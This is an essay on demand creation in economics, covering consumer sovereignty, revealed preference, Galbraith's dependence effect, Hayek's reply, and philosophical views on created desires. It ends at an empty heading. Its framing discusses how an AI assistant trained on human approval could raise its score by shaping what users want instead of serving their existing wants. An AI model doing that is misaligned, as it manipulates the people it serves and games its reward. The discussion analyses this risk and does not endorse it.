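# Demand creation in markets and what it implies for AI systems rewarded by user satisfaction

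## Wants, satisfaction and what a supplier is paid for

Demand creation means raising demand for a product by changing what people want. In the more familiar kind of sale, the seller provides something the buyer already wants. Most selling probably involves some of both, and economists have disagreed about the proportions since at least the 1950s. The question also matters for AI assistants, because developers train them partly on how much people like their answers.

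A want, or preference, is whatever a person is disposed to choose or seek. A created want is one the person would not have had without the actions of whoever supplies what satisfies it. Unlike thirst, a preference for one brand of cola over another that tastes the same is very likely a created want.

### Consumer sovereignty

Consumer sovereignty is the view that what consumers independently want both steers production and justifies it. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production", but the economist William Harold Hutt introduced the term only in 1936. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, finds that the concept rests on an analogy with democracy, in which buying a product resembles voting for it and competition makes employers servants of the public. A reviewer in *The Economic Journal* admitted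 to not understanding what the term meant, but consumer sovereignty later became a common assumption of economic theory.

The term "consumer sovereignty" covers a factual claim, that production in a market responds to consumers' wants, and a standard of judgment, that an economy does well to the extent that it fulfills them. In the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty*, Rothenberg warns against reading either as a case for leaving markets alone. That case also requires that people know their own wants best, that their purchases express those wants, and that competition forces producers to respond to those purchases. A planning authority could in principle honor consumer sovereignty without a free market, by using questionnaires to find out what people want and then making it.

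Consumers can also have free choice without much sovereignty, as in Rothenberg's example of commercial television. Viewers pick their channel and may feel that they are voting for programs. But sponsors pay for the programs, and viewing matters to them only as far as they think it leads to sales of their products. The viewer's influence is therefore "far less direct and decisive" than it looks. Suppliers provide what they are paid to provide, which may not be what viewers want.

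Rothenberg pictures a buyer's choice as an arrow and the underlying want as the target. Information moves the arrow, as when a sodium label helps someone who wants less salt pick the right can, but persuasion may move the target. Rothenberg concedes that if sellers can move the target easily and often, there is little reason to organize production around people's exact wants. It might be more efficient to make whatever is cheap and persuade people that they want it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued in 1958 that producers in rich countries already create many of the wants they satisfy.

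### Why economists usually take wants as given

No economist denies that tastes change. Most leave the change out of their models, and they have had several reasons for doing so.

Milton Friedman justified taking wants as given by a division of labor in which psychologists study how wants form and economists trace what follows from any given set of wants. Albert and Hahnel quote this passage in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* in order to dispute it. Friedman adds that the abstraction must be justified by predicting well. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gave a reason based on production. Firms must organize long before they sell, and the longer the process takes, the further ahead they have to anticipate what buyers will want. Such planning presupposes that wants are stable.

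Economists gained a third reason to treat wants as given in 1977, when George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, so long as prices, incomes and information vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, economists largely abandoned the subject of preference change afterwards. Treating wants as given is also attractive because economists then never have to say whose wants are good.

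The same entry also collects evidence that wants do change. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, and children lose interest in what once delighted them. People plan around their future wants, for instance by arranging their surroundings to curb an appetite, which would make little sense if wants never changed.

Some of economics' best-known results also depend on this simplification. The theorems that competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no one could gain without someone else losing, assume fixed tastes. Albert and Hahnel revive a worry about these theorems that the economist C. C. von Weizsäcker raised in 1971. Tastes that change for reasons outside the economy pose little problem, but it is much less clear what the theorems mean if the economy itself changes tastes. One of von Weizsäcker's examples was firms that advertise to increase their profits.

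So the assumption that tastes are fixed is reasonable for some purposes and useless for others. It is probably fine for predicting what a tax on salty snacks will do to next year's sales, but it can't help us find out whether snack makers shape tastes, because it rules that out from the start.

### Reading wants off choices

To use wants as data, economists need a way to observe them. The standard method, revealed preference, goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938 and infers what people want from what they choose. In its simplest form, option X is at least as good as option Y for a person who chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. The person strictly prefers X if they also never choose Y when X is available.

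The method comes with a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who chooses X when Y is available should not choose Y and reject X from any other set that contains both. A diner who takes the soup over the salad in January and the salad over the soup in June, at the same prices, fails the test. But the test cannot distinguish an inconsistent diner from one whose tastes have changed. To detect a change in wants, the analyst has to assign preferences to dates and allow them to differ from one date to another.

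Economists also disagree about what they are measuring. Some hold that a preference is only a pattern in a person's choices. Others hold that it is a state of mind that, together with beliefs, produces choices. The second view makes it easier to distinguish a change in what someone believes from a change in what they want. For example, someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities will probably switch brands if they stop believing it, even though they still want healthy teeth. A seller who changes what people buy may therefore have changed their beliefs, their deeper wants, or both, and sales figures alone are not enough to tell which.

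*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot work out both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behavior alone, without adding assumptions about what is reasonable. Someone who orders fries every day may love fries, or may wish every afternoon that they had ordered something else, and the orders would look the same. Asking people directly helps somewhat, but they do not always answer honestly, and the wording of the question can sway them.

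### Getting what one wants, and feeling satisfied

Most economists go further and measure a person's welfare by how fully they get what they want. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, compares this view with two rivals. One holds that welfare consists in mental states such as happiness, and the other that it consists in having certain goods, such as health and friendship, whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

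In the economists' technical sense, a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred happens, whether or not the person feels anything as a result. If a traveler wants their house to survive a storm and it does, that want is satisfied as soon as the storm passes, even if the news takes a week to reach them. A person can also feel satisfied without getting what they wanted. For example, a diner who wants wild salmon may be delighted with farmed salmon sold under a false label.

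Views differ on which wants count. The simplest view counts all of a person's actual preferences, including those based on mistakes. Fumagalli defends a view that counts informed preferences, the ones people can form with accurate information and some considered judgment. A more demanding view counts only the preferences a person would have with complete information and an unlimited ability to reason.

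One objection to equating welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics*, is that policy makers could then make people better off by molding their wants, without improving their conditions. The objection applies equally to firms that create demand. Economists can weaken it by claiming only that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they are looking after themselves and judge their own interests well. But this narrower claim creates a problem for anyone who studies markets, because a supplier who interferes with people's judgment also makes their preferences less reliable as evidence of what benefits them.

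### Scores and optimizers

A supplier's reward depends on a satisfaction score, which is any measured stand-in for satisfaction, rather than on satisfaction itself in either sense of the word. Purchases are the oldest such measure, and others include time spent, ratings and expressions of approval. All of them are imprecise. A purchase reflects what the buyer expected before trying the product. Time spent in a restaurant goes up when guests linger happily over coffee, but also when the waiter is slow with the bill. Ratings come only from people who choose to leave them, and a thumbs-up records a reaction at one moment.

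Online platforms build their recommender systems, the software that chooses which items each user sees, around what people do more than what they report. Franklin and colleagues describe commercial systems as aiming to get users to click, buy or stay longer. Platforms have largely given up on systems that use people's explicit ratings, because those systems predicted behavior less well. In effect, platforms apply revealed preference on a very large scale, with all the difficulties just described.

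An optimizer is a firm, an algorithm or an AI system that searches for whatever raises its score, whether or not anyone intends the result. Much of this searching involves no plan, since selecting among designs also counts as optimization. Imagine a company with forty canteens, in which each cook salts the soup to their own taste. Twice a year, head office looks at repeat orders and tells every cook to copy the five best-selling recipes. Nobody at head office has an opinion about salt. But if people who eat salty soup every day come to find milder soup flat, the salty recipes will get repeat orders and spread. After a few rounds, the company will have changed its customers' tastes without anyone deciding to.

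The example depends on the half-year interval because the habit needs time to show up in the orders, and a one-day trial would measure only first impressions.

### Two ways to raise a score

Many satisfaction scores depend on how closely what someone gets matches what they want. Suppose a diner likes soup with a saltiness of 5 on some scale, and a restaurant that uses a cheap, salty stock serves it at 8. If the diner's rating is 10 minus the gap between the two numbers, the soup gets a 7. The restaurant can raise the rating to 10 by making its own stock and bringing the saltiness down to 5. It can also get a 10 by serving the same soup until the diner grows used to it and likes it at 8. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell the two apart. The second route is want-shaping, which means raising a satisfaction score by changing what people want instead of serving what they already want.

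People's taste for salt does adapt to what they eat, at least when their diet changes a good deal. *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982) reports an experiment in which a group of young adults kept to low-sodium diets for five months. The level of salt they found most pleasant in soup and crackers fell, while it did not fall in a comparison group who ate as they liked. *The Influence of Taste Liking*, a review of research on taste and diet, reports that people also come to prefer saltier food when they take in more sodium. It adds that the trials that lowered people's liking for salt cut sodium by more than a fifth, and that smaller changes may have no effect. A canteen that feeds someone every working day might therefore change their taste for salt, though a restaurant they visit once a month probably would not.

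Wants can also shrink. In *The Original Affluent Society*, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that hunter-gatherers lived in a kind of plenty because people can satisfy their wants "either by producing much or desiring little". A supplier rewarded for customers' contentment could gain by teaching them to expect less, while one paid for each sale has an incentive to make them want more. Whether an optimizer would increase or reduce people's wants therefore depends on what it is rewarded for.

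Nearly everything people consume affects what they want later. In Albert and Hahnel's example, a child who has piano lessons grows up more likely to prefer classical concerts. A restaurant with better cooking also makes its regulars harder to please. Such a change counts as want-shaping only if it is part of what raises the score, so that an optimizer would keep doing whatever causes it. The question, then, is when an optimizer will raise its score by serving the wants people have and when it will do so by changing them.

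The question of what a supplier is paid for applies to AI assistants because developers train them to win people's approval. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant so that the second model scores its answers highly. The score represents approval, which depends on both the answer and what the person judging it wants from an answer, so it can rise if either changes.

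## Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

In the United States of the 1950s, conservatives and liberals alike treated rising production as the main test of the country's success. Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, argued that this made sense in a poor country but much less sense in a rich one. He complained that Americans counted vacuum cleaners as part of their standard of living and street cleaners as a regrettable expense, and so had clean houses and filthy streets. To justify spending more on the streets, he had to show that extra private goods mattered less than people supposed, so he argued that producers create the wants that these goods satisfy. Friedrich Hayek, an economist known for defending free markets, replied in 1961 that the conclusion did not follow. Galbraith published a stronger version of his argument in 1967.

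### Why more goods were supposed to matter

An established principle in economics, diminishing marginal utility, seemed to favor Galbraith. According to this principle, each additional unit of a good gives its owner less satisfaction than the one before. An extra loaf that would have mattered enormously to a hungry family in early nineteenth-century England hardly matters to a family with a full bread bin. People also tend to buy what they need most first. So as a country grows richer, each addition to its output should matter less.

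According to Galbraith, economists escaped this conclusion by pointing out that people with enough bread move on to other goods, and that the first unit of a new good may satisfy as much as the first loaf did. They also refused to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. Someone who was once glad of a roof that didn't leak may now buy cable television, but economists held that the two satisfactions can't be compared because the person's circumstances and tastes have changed. Galbraith thought this contrary to common sense but conceded that he couldn't prove it wrong, since nobody can show for certain that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbor's new car. So he attacked a different assumption, that wants originate with consumers.

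### The argument of 1958

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. The case for producing more in a rich country rests on the urgency of the wants that the extra goods satisfy.
2. A want can be urgent only if it is original with the person who has it. Above all, the process that satisfies the want must not also have created it.
3. In a rich country, production creates many of the wants it satisfies. This happens passively, when people see what others own and want the same, and actively, when producers advertise.
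4. So the urgency of those wants cannot justify the production.

Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants depend on the process that satisfies them, whether through advertising or through consumers copying one another. Including copying makes his argument apply to far more goods, but also makes it much easier to attack.

For his claim about copying, Galbraith drew on the economist James Duesenberry, who argued that in a society that prizes a high standard of living, the desire for better goods can drive spending more strongly than the needs those goods are supposed to meet. His evidence on advertising was mainly how much firms spend on it. In a later edition he put the American total for 1987 at about $110 billion, though he acknowledged that not all of it went toward creating wants. He added that a new product needs a campaign to introduce it, and that a firm planning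 to sell more has to plan on advertising more. This is weak evidence that advertising creates wants, because firms might spend just as heavily on advertising that only moved customers from one brand to another or told them about a sale.

Galbraith also argued that if advertisers can talk a person into a want, it can't have been very pressing, because a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him that he needs food. This argument doesn't depend on where wants come from. It is a decent rule of thumb for breakfast cereal, but it fails for important needs that people don't feel. Someone with high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and may take a lot of persuading to start on tablets that may save their life.

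### The demons, the squirrel and the doctor

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots, or orange squash. He says we should applaud the effort to find the man what he wants, however odd the passion. But if the man cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stir them up further, he might wonder whether he needs more shirts or fewer demons. Galbraith objects to this circle, in which satisfying a want brings on more wanting. He doesn't object to silly wants as such, and says one can make an admirable case for satisfying wants with frivolous or even immoral origins.

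He then compares people who urge more production to satisfy the wants it creates with an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning. The man with the demons might have been gaining on them a little, but the squirrel makes no progress, although the onlooker thinks it does.

In the last illustration, a kindly citizen believes the town is short of hospital beds and keeps asking passersby for money to buy more. The citizen refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with a car to keep the beds full. This is the closest of Galbraith's illustrations to a firm that advertises, because one person creates the need and another suffers it.

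The story is also awkward for Galbraith, because a pedestrian with a broken leg urgently needs a bed even if the doctor caused the injury. But the town is no better off for treating injuries that its own doctor inflicted, so it shouldn't count the treatment as a gain, and stopping him from driving would cost less. The story therefore supports the claim that one shouldn't count the satisfaction of a want as a gain without also counting what happened when someone created it. It doesn't support the stronger premise that a created want can't be urgent.

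### How much Galbraith concluded

Galbraith's formal conclusion is only that economists can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. "It may be the same," he writes. A family might want ten things and have eight of them. Over a decade they acquire four more, while neighbors and advertisers give them four new wants. They now have much more than before but still lack two of the things they want, so whether they seem better off depends on whether we count what they have or what they lack. This doubt is enough for Galbraith's argument, because if nobody can be sure that more private output makes people better off, there is less reason to put it before schools and clean streets.

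Shortly afterwards Galbraith goes further. He says the demand for many goods would not exist unless someone contrived it, so its urgency "ex contrivance" is zero, and so is the marginal utility of the country's total output without advertising and salesmanship. "Ex" here means "without", as in a share sold ex dividend, which makes the statement close to a truism. If nobody had created the want, satisfying it would have been worth nothing. A reader who overlooks the "ex" may take him to mean that satisfying the want is worth nothing even once it exists, which does not follow.

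### Forerunners

Galbraith remarked that few of the book's ideas would be new to other economists, and this was true of his ideas about the origin of wants. Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, had divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative ones, which people feel only if meeting those needs makes them superior to others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable. But he expected people to meet their absolute needs fairly soon, perhaps within a century, and then to prefer spending their energy on something other than getting richer.

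In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Frank Knight (1922) also doubted that economists could treat wants as data at all, calling them the "most obstinately unknown of all the unknowns" in their science. Dunn (2011), in *The management of specific demand*, quotes a passage from 1924 in which Knight accepts treating wants as given for short-run problems but not for the long run. Knight compares economic activity to a river and wants to its channel. The channel determines where the river runs at any moment, but over a long period the river shapes the channel. Dunn also quotes Alfred Marshall, who wrote that after the earliest stages of human development, new activities give rise to new wants more than the reverse. Galbraith's contribution was mainly to use this familiar observation to challenge the priority that economists gave to production.

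### Hayek: people learn nearly all their wants

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (*Southern Economic Journal*, 1961), Hayek began by agreeing with Galbraith that people would not want most of the things they want if they did not live in a society where others provide them. He thought innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest.

Hayek denied that a want's being learned shows how much it matters. If wants were unimportant because they aren't innate, he argued, all human culture would be unimportant. Nobody felt a need for literature before it existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature and even employ writers to help. On Galbraith's reasoning, these writers create the want that their work satisfies, so the want can't justify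 the work. Hayek thought Keynes's two classes of needs were similarly flawed because they leave out most of what people in a civilized society want. For example, someone may want to hear a string quartet without needing it to stay alive or trying to impress anyone.

The example of literature seems to defeat the premise that a want must be original with a person in order to be urgent. A defender of Galbraith could object that Hayek has changed the words, from "original" to "innate" and from "urgent" to "urgent or important". Galbraith could agree that novels are important but deny that a rich country urgently needs more of them, since nobody dies without them. But if "urgent" means something like "necessary for survival", then most of what a rich country produces was never urgent, whoever created the wants for it, and the dependence effect adds nothing to the argument.

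David Henderson, who wrote the biography of Galbraith in Econlib's encyclopedia, considers this Hayek's most fundamental criticism. Hayek's other objection is at least as important for understanding sellers who try to change wants.

### Hayek: influencing wants is not determining them

Galbraith writes that wants depend on production, or are its fruits. Hayek complains that such phrases let Galbraith suggest that producers determine what people want without saying so. Production does shape wants in one sense. People without firm habits tend to find out what they want by looking at what their neighbors do and at what shops, catalogues and advertisements display, then choosing what they like best. But no particular producer can deliberately determine what a particular consumer will want. Each producer would like to, but how far any of them succeeds depends on what all the others do and on many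 other things.

Hayek thinks that competition weakens each seller's influence on consumers. Sellers' joint but uncoordinated efforts are only one of the influences that shape tastes, and every consumer still chooses among the competing offers. He also expects that, even if each consumer were under pressure from only one producer, the example of friends and neighbors would soon offset the harm.

Hayek also thinks critics exaggerate how much of this copying is a contest for status. Even when it is a contest for status, it doesn't show that people have more income than they can use. Some Europeans used to go without enough food to dress respectably. Their priorities may have been misguided, but nobody would infer that they had money to spare.

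Hayek then concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He thinks producers can't do this and that Galbraith could hardly make the claim credible. Still, his concession makes part of the dispute a question of fact about how much control suppliers have.

The concession fits oddly with what Hayek said about literature. If the origin of a want has no bearing on its importance, it shouldn't matter whether a single company or a whole culture determined it. Perhaps the loss of consumer sovereignty bothered him, since consumers no longer steer production if producers choose their wants. That objection is about who controls production, and it would apply even if the wants were important. Hayek certainly cared about control, since he read *The Affluent Society* as a socialist argument meant to justify forcing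 people to spend their income on purposes that Galbraith approved of.

### Discovering wants

Hayek's remark about displays of goods suggests that sellers may help people discover what they want. *Does Advertising Create Preferences?* (Bowser, 2021) quotes the economist Israel Kirzner, who took this view in 1973. Kirzner says that a producer must alert consumers to a product's existence, and sometimes to the desirability of a product they already know about. This relieves consumers of having to be their own entrepreneurs. For example, someone who sees a bicycle for the first time and wants one may have wanted all along to get around quickly without feeding a horse. In that case, the seller has changed their beliefs about how to do so, but not the deeper want.

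Bowser offers failed products as evidence against Galbraith. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its cola with a new recipe, New Coke. It spent more on advertising, doubled its price promotions and offered deep discounts, but reversed the launch after 77 days. Bowser argues that the dependence effect could be true only if products never failed after an advertising campaign. That test is far too strict, because a company can have a great deal of influence over wants and still fail sometimes. New Coke is also strange evidence that consumers' wants are independent, because it failed due to people's attachment to the old recipe, which Coca-Cola's earlier marketing had probably helped to form. The episode suggests that a company can't easily undo a want it helped to create.

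A bigger problem for the discovery view is that people's satisfaction afterwards can't confirm it. If someone tries a product and likes it, Kirzner's followers can say that the want already existed. But people whose diets become saltier come to like saltier food, so they too would report liking what they eat. Their reaction to the first few mouthfuls, before their taste adapts, is better evidence of what they wanted beforehand. By that standard, many purchases are probably discoveries, but probably not all.

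### The stronger version of 1967

Hayek had said that Galbraith could hardly make a credible case that producers deliberately control wants. In *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith (1967) tried to make a similar case about large companies, such as carmakers, which must commit money and skilled staff long before they have anything to sell. He argued that these companies can't leave their sales to chance, so they control their prices as far as they can and then have to make sure that people buy the planned quantity at those prices. He called this the management of demand.

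Rising incomes make demand creation possible. Galbraith says nobody can persuade a starving person to prefer a circus to bread, but a well-fed person can be persuaded to choose a circus over bread, or one circus over another. Most goods in a rich country serve psychological wants, such as the wish for achievement or social acceptance, and these wants are not tied to physical needs. Television then let companies reach nearly everyone, including people who don't read.

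Galbraith contrasts two accounts of who decides what gets produced. In the "accepted sequence" of the textbooks, consumers decide what they want and producers follow. In the "revised sequence", producers decide what to make and then manage consumers so that they buy it. He says that the two sequences exist "side by side", like the two directions of a reversible chemical reaction. Small firms still follow their customers, and the customers of large firms can still refuse to be persuaded.

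Galbraith also restates the point in economists' terms. The textbook consumer spreads spending so that the last dollar brings the same satisfaction whatever it buys. If the last dollar spent on cars brings less satisfaction than the last dollar spent on housing, the consumer should spend more on housing. Galbraith observes that General Motors could also correct the imbalance by changing its selling strategy. Either way, the consumer would reach a perfect textbook equilibrium. He infers that public regulation should be assessed differently, because people who object that a rule against dangerous car designs interferes with the buyer's free choice may really be defending the company's freedom to manage the buyer.

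In Galbraith's account, companies manage demand with a lot of trial and error. A company with growing sales keeps its methods. One with flat or falling sales changes its advertising, its design or the product itself until something works. Its rivals respond in the same way. Companies that can't afford to keep up, such as the carmakers Packard and Studebaker, disappear, and the others hold fairly steady shares of the market.

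Such a company optimizes its products and its persuasion together, which weakens Galbraith's case. When a carmaker redesigns a car that isn't selling, a believer in consumer sovereignty will say that customers forced the change, while Galbraith counts the redesign as part of managing them. He opens his chapter with a *Fortune* report about the drug company Bristol-Myers, which starts with consumer tests and market research, forms an idea of a marketing opportunity and perhaps of an advertising campaign, and only then asks its laboratories for a product. This process fits a firm that finds out what people want at least as well as it fits one that tells them what to want.

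Critics often mentioned the Edsel, a radically designed new Ford that the public would not buy. Galbraith conceded that the management of demand "doesn't work perfectly" and said that the Edsel was famous because such failures were exceptional. The decline of General Motors is harder for him to explain. He had written that because the company made about half of all cars, its designs were the current fashion. Henderson points out in Econlib that by 2005 its share of the American market had fallen to less than half that level. In a foreword to a later edition of *The New Industrial State*, Galbraith's son James replied that the Japanese companies that challenged American carmakers belonged to a planning system of their own. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Hayek's argument that rival sellers limit what any one of them can do.

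### The best answer open to Galbraith

Galbraith's argument is stronger if he gives up the idea that a company controls individual customers. He writes that the management of demand works "not on the individual but on the mass", and that anyone with enough determination can ignore it. So Hayek was right that every consumer still has a choice, but companies can still manage total demand. Suppose a campaign leads 3 percent of a million households to buy a second television. Every household was free to refuse, yet the manufacturer can plan on 30,000 sales without knowing which households will buy.

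Rivalry among sellers also protects consumers less than Hayek suggests. Two competing detergent makers may cancel out the effect of each other's advertising on market share, but both are telling people that white laundry matters. Galbraith describes advertising as a whole as propaganda for "goods in general". Sellers promote different products, but they all encourage people to buy something. He suggests that without this persuasion, people might have lost interest in having more goods as they grew richer, and might have worked less reliably to get them, which is roughly the future Keynes had predicted.

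Hayek relied on the example of friends and neighbors to offset the pressure from any one producer. But he also noted that once producers have swayed some consumers, those consumers influence the rest, so other people's example can also spread a producer's influence.

None of this quite meets Hayek's condition, because no producer deliberately determines the total effect. But the dependence effect doesn't require intent. If the combined efforts of thousands of companies make people want more goods, production has created those wants.

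Galbraith could then drop the claim that created wants can't be urgent, since the examples of the injured pedestrians and Hayek's novels both show that it is false. He could keep the claim that an industry can't justify itself merely by pointing to wants it has created. Literature can be defended by what reading does for people, without citing a demand that writers and teachers helped to produce. Some heavily advertised goods could be defended in the same way, though others probably could not.

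This version of the argument is probably right, but it is weaker than the one Galbraith needed in *The Affluent Society*. It gives no reason to think money would do more good in public hands. As Hayek pointed out, people whom sellers have persuaded to spend unwisely may still have important needs that more income would help them meet. The argument also assumes that advertising increases total demand rather than just shifting it from one good to another, and Galbraith never measured whether it does.

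### Which wants producers create

Even if Galbraith was right that producers create wants, he did not explain which ones they create. In 1958 he wrote that "we do not manufacture wants for goods we do not produce", which ties each created want to a product that someone already makes. For example, a bakery that is equipped to bake white loaves will advertise white loaves. A more ambitious bakery would work out which of twenty kinds of bread was cheapest to bake, then try to give its customers a taste for that one.

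Galbraith came closer to this in 1967, when he argued that large companies shape consumers' behavior to suit the companies' needs. But he meant mainly the needs for security, predictable sales and growth, and a want that serves those needs may be expensive for a company to satisfy. By his own account, carmakers kept up demand by redesigning their cars, which smaller companies could not afford to do.

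Galbraith did not show that producers can choose among several wants to create, or that supplying the cheapest one saves them more than they spend on changing people's tastes. Both claims are needed to conclude that producers create the wants that are cheapest to satisfy. If persuasion is expensive enough, a bakery does better to bake the bread its customers already like.

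## Whether it is good to create a want and then satisfy it

Suppose a bakery does give its customers a taste for its cheapest loaf, and they buy it every day and like it. It isn't obvious whether the bakery has done them any good. Hayek's example of literature suggests that we can't tell just from how the want originated. Philosophers have mostly discussed the question without mentioning markets, as a problem for the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want.

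Hemmerich (2023) points out in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that many debates about that theory rely only on the principle that having a given desire satisfied is better than having it frustrated. This principle implies that a hungry person is better off eating, but it doesn't settle whether becoming hungry and then eating makes anyone better off. To settle that, the theory needs a rule for adding up a person's satisfied and frustrated wants.

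### Parfit's addictive drug

The most obvious rule gives each satisfied want a positive number and each frustrated want a negative one, with larger numbers for stronger wants, and adds them up. Derek Parfit (1984) calls theories that use this rule "summative" and offers a counterexample in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*.

Someone proposes to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but you never will, because you have ample supplies. You spend the rest of each day as you do now.

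Most people would refuse, and would regret the addiction if someone forced it on them. But the regret might be mild, since the only inconvenience is having to carry supplies. Suppose satisfying each morning's craving adds 10 to the sum, and the unmet wish to be free of the addiction subtracts 2 a day. The sum then rises by 8 a day, or 2,920 a year, although you enjoy nothing new. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes your life better.

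One possible repair is to ignore any want that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that agony isn't bad for anyone. Someone in agony badly wants to be out of that state but would also prefer not to have that want, since a state they didn't dislike wouldn't hurt. Under this repair, that want wouldn't count. Parfit prefers to count only "global" preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you took the morning cravings into account when you formed that preference, so they don't count again.

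Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, replies that it is unclear which preferences are global. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher, which is a major ambition but not a preference about a whole life. If a preference about part of a life, considered as a whole, also counts as global, then so does a preference for this morning's injection, because the injection can be considered as a whole too.

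Heathwood also doubts that the case is possible. You would have to want the injection badly, know that you were getting it, go on wanting it while you got it, and still feel no pleasure. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so on his account the injection must be pleasant. In that case the drug is much like a morning coffee, which does no harm to someone who can always get one. You would still wish you weren't addicted. Heathwood compares this to having an aversion to innocent pleasures because of a severe religious upbringing. It would be best to lose the aversion, but people who can't might as well enjoy the pleasures.

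This is a good reply if the drug is like coffee. It is less convincing if you want the injection mainly to avoid the pain of going without. The injection then only prevents a harm that the drug made possible, much as the hospital beds in Galbraith's story treat people whom the town doctor has run over. Even someone who adds up satisfied wants can refuse to count this one, because such theories normally count only what people want for its own sake. Real cravings are probably a mixture of both kinds of want.

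Another of Hemmerich's counterexamples doesn't involve addiction. Gertrude turns 80 and forms the desire to live past 70, then the desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. Each is satisfied as soon as she has it, so if we simply add up satisfied wants, her life improves each time. Hemmerich separates these desires from feeling glad or grateful to have lived so long, which might be good for her. If merely having such wants benefited people, a supplier could benefit them by creating the wants, without supplying anything.

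### Counting only frustrated wants

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues for what the paper calls antifrustrationism, the view that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all, other things being equal. This implies that a seller who creates a want leaves the customer neither better nor worse off by satisfying it, and worse off by failing to. According to Hemmerich, Peter Singer once tentatively defended a similar view, in which creating a want enters a debt in a moral ledger and satisfying it cancels the debt.

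Hemmerich gives formulas for antifrustrationism and three rival rules. They become simple if we leave out aversions and partly satisfied wants. Let S be the total strength of a person's satisfied wants and F that of the frustrated ones. The table's example is a person with S = 8 and F = 2. A supplier can either create a new want of strength 5 and satisfy it, or remove the frustrated want without satisfying it.

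| Rule | Welfare | At the start | New want created and satisfied | Frustrated want removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | S | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Differentialism | S − F | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Proportionalism | S ÷ (S + F) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Antifrustrationism | −F | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Only antifrustrationism gives the supplier no credit for the new want. It therefore handles Parfit's drug and Gertrude's birthday without difficulty.

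The main objection to antifrustrationism is that zero is the best score anyone can get. Someone with a thousand satisfied wants and no frustrated ones scores zero, the same as someone who wants nothing. Hemmerich imagines Anna, who is so depressed that her only desire is to lie in bed all day, which she does. Antifrustrationism and proportionalism both imply that Anna is as well off as a person can be. Under antifrustrationism, a full and happy life with one small disappointment scores below zero, which suggests that it isn't worth living. Fehige accepts this conclusion. Singer considered avoiding it by adding a fixed amount to everyone's score but conceded that the addition seemed ad hoc.

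Fehige's paper appeared in the collection *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998), whose symposium on possible wants is mostly about births and deaths. A critic of advertising might hope to apply antifrustrationism to the wants that sellers create but not to whole lives. If Hayek was right that people learn nearly all their wants from others, that critic still has to answer the original question of which learned wants count in a life's favor.

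It seems more promising to drop Fehige's starting assumption that only preferences and their satisfaction matter. We could then say that satisfying a created want adds nothing in itself, but enjoying the result does. Parfit's drug, at least as he describes it, adds no enjoyment, and neither do Gertrude's new desires, while a full life contains much more enjoyment than Anna's. This is probably the most plausible form of the view, but it is of limited use against the bakery, whose customers enjoy their bread.

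### In defense of the satisfied customer

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) defends created wants more directly. Its example is an insomniac who watches late-night infomercials and ends up wanting a vacuum device for cutting hair. If the want has gone by the time the device arrives, the buyer gains nothing, because a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it when they get the thing. If the purchase wrecks their budget, they are worse off overall. But if they can afford it, are pleased when it comes, and go on liking it, Heathwood says they are better off, however objectionable the marketing was.

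Some would object that the insomniac never really wanted the device. Heathwood thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of the person's other desires. If there is such a conflict, satisfying the desire may well do more harm than good, and we can say so without calling it inauthentic.

Heathwood treats poor taste the same way. Someone who enjoys piped music in a dentist's waiting room is doing as well, for that hour, as a twin who gets equal enjoyment from Mozart. Over a lifetime the twin may do better, since people get bored with piped music and may never want it very intensely. But someone who will never be able to afford concerts and fancy dinners is probably better off without a taste for them.

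The last point gives the bakery a partial defense. Customers who have learned to love the loaf that is cheapest to make have more money left for other things, as long as the bakery lowers its price. If it charges the same as before, it keeps the savings, and the customers gain only if they enjoy the new loaf more than the old one.

### The fox and the grapes

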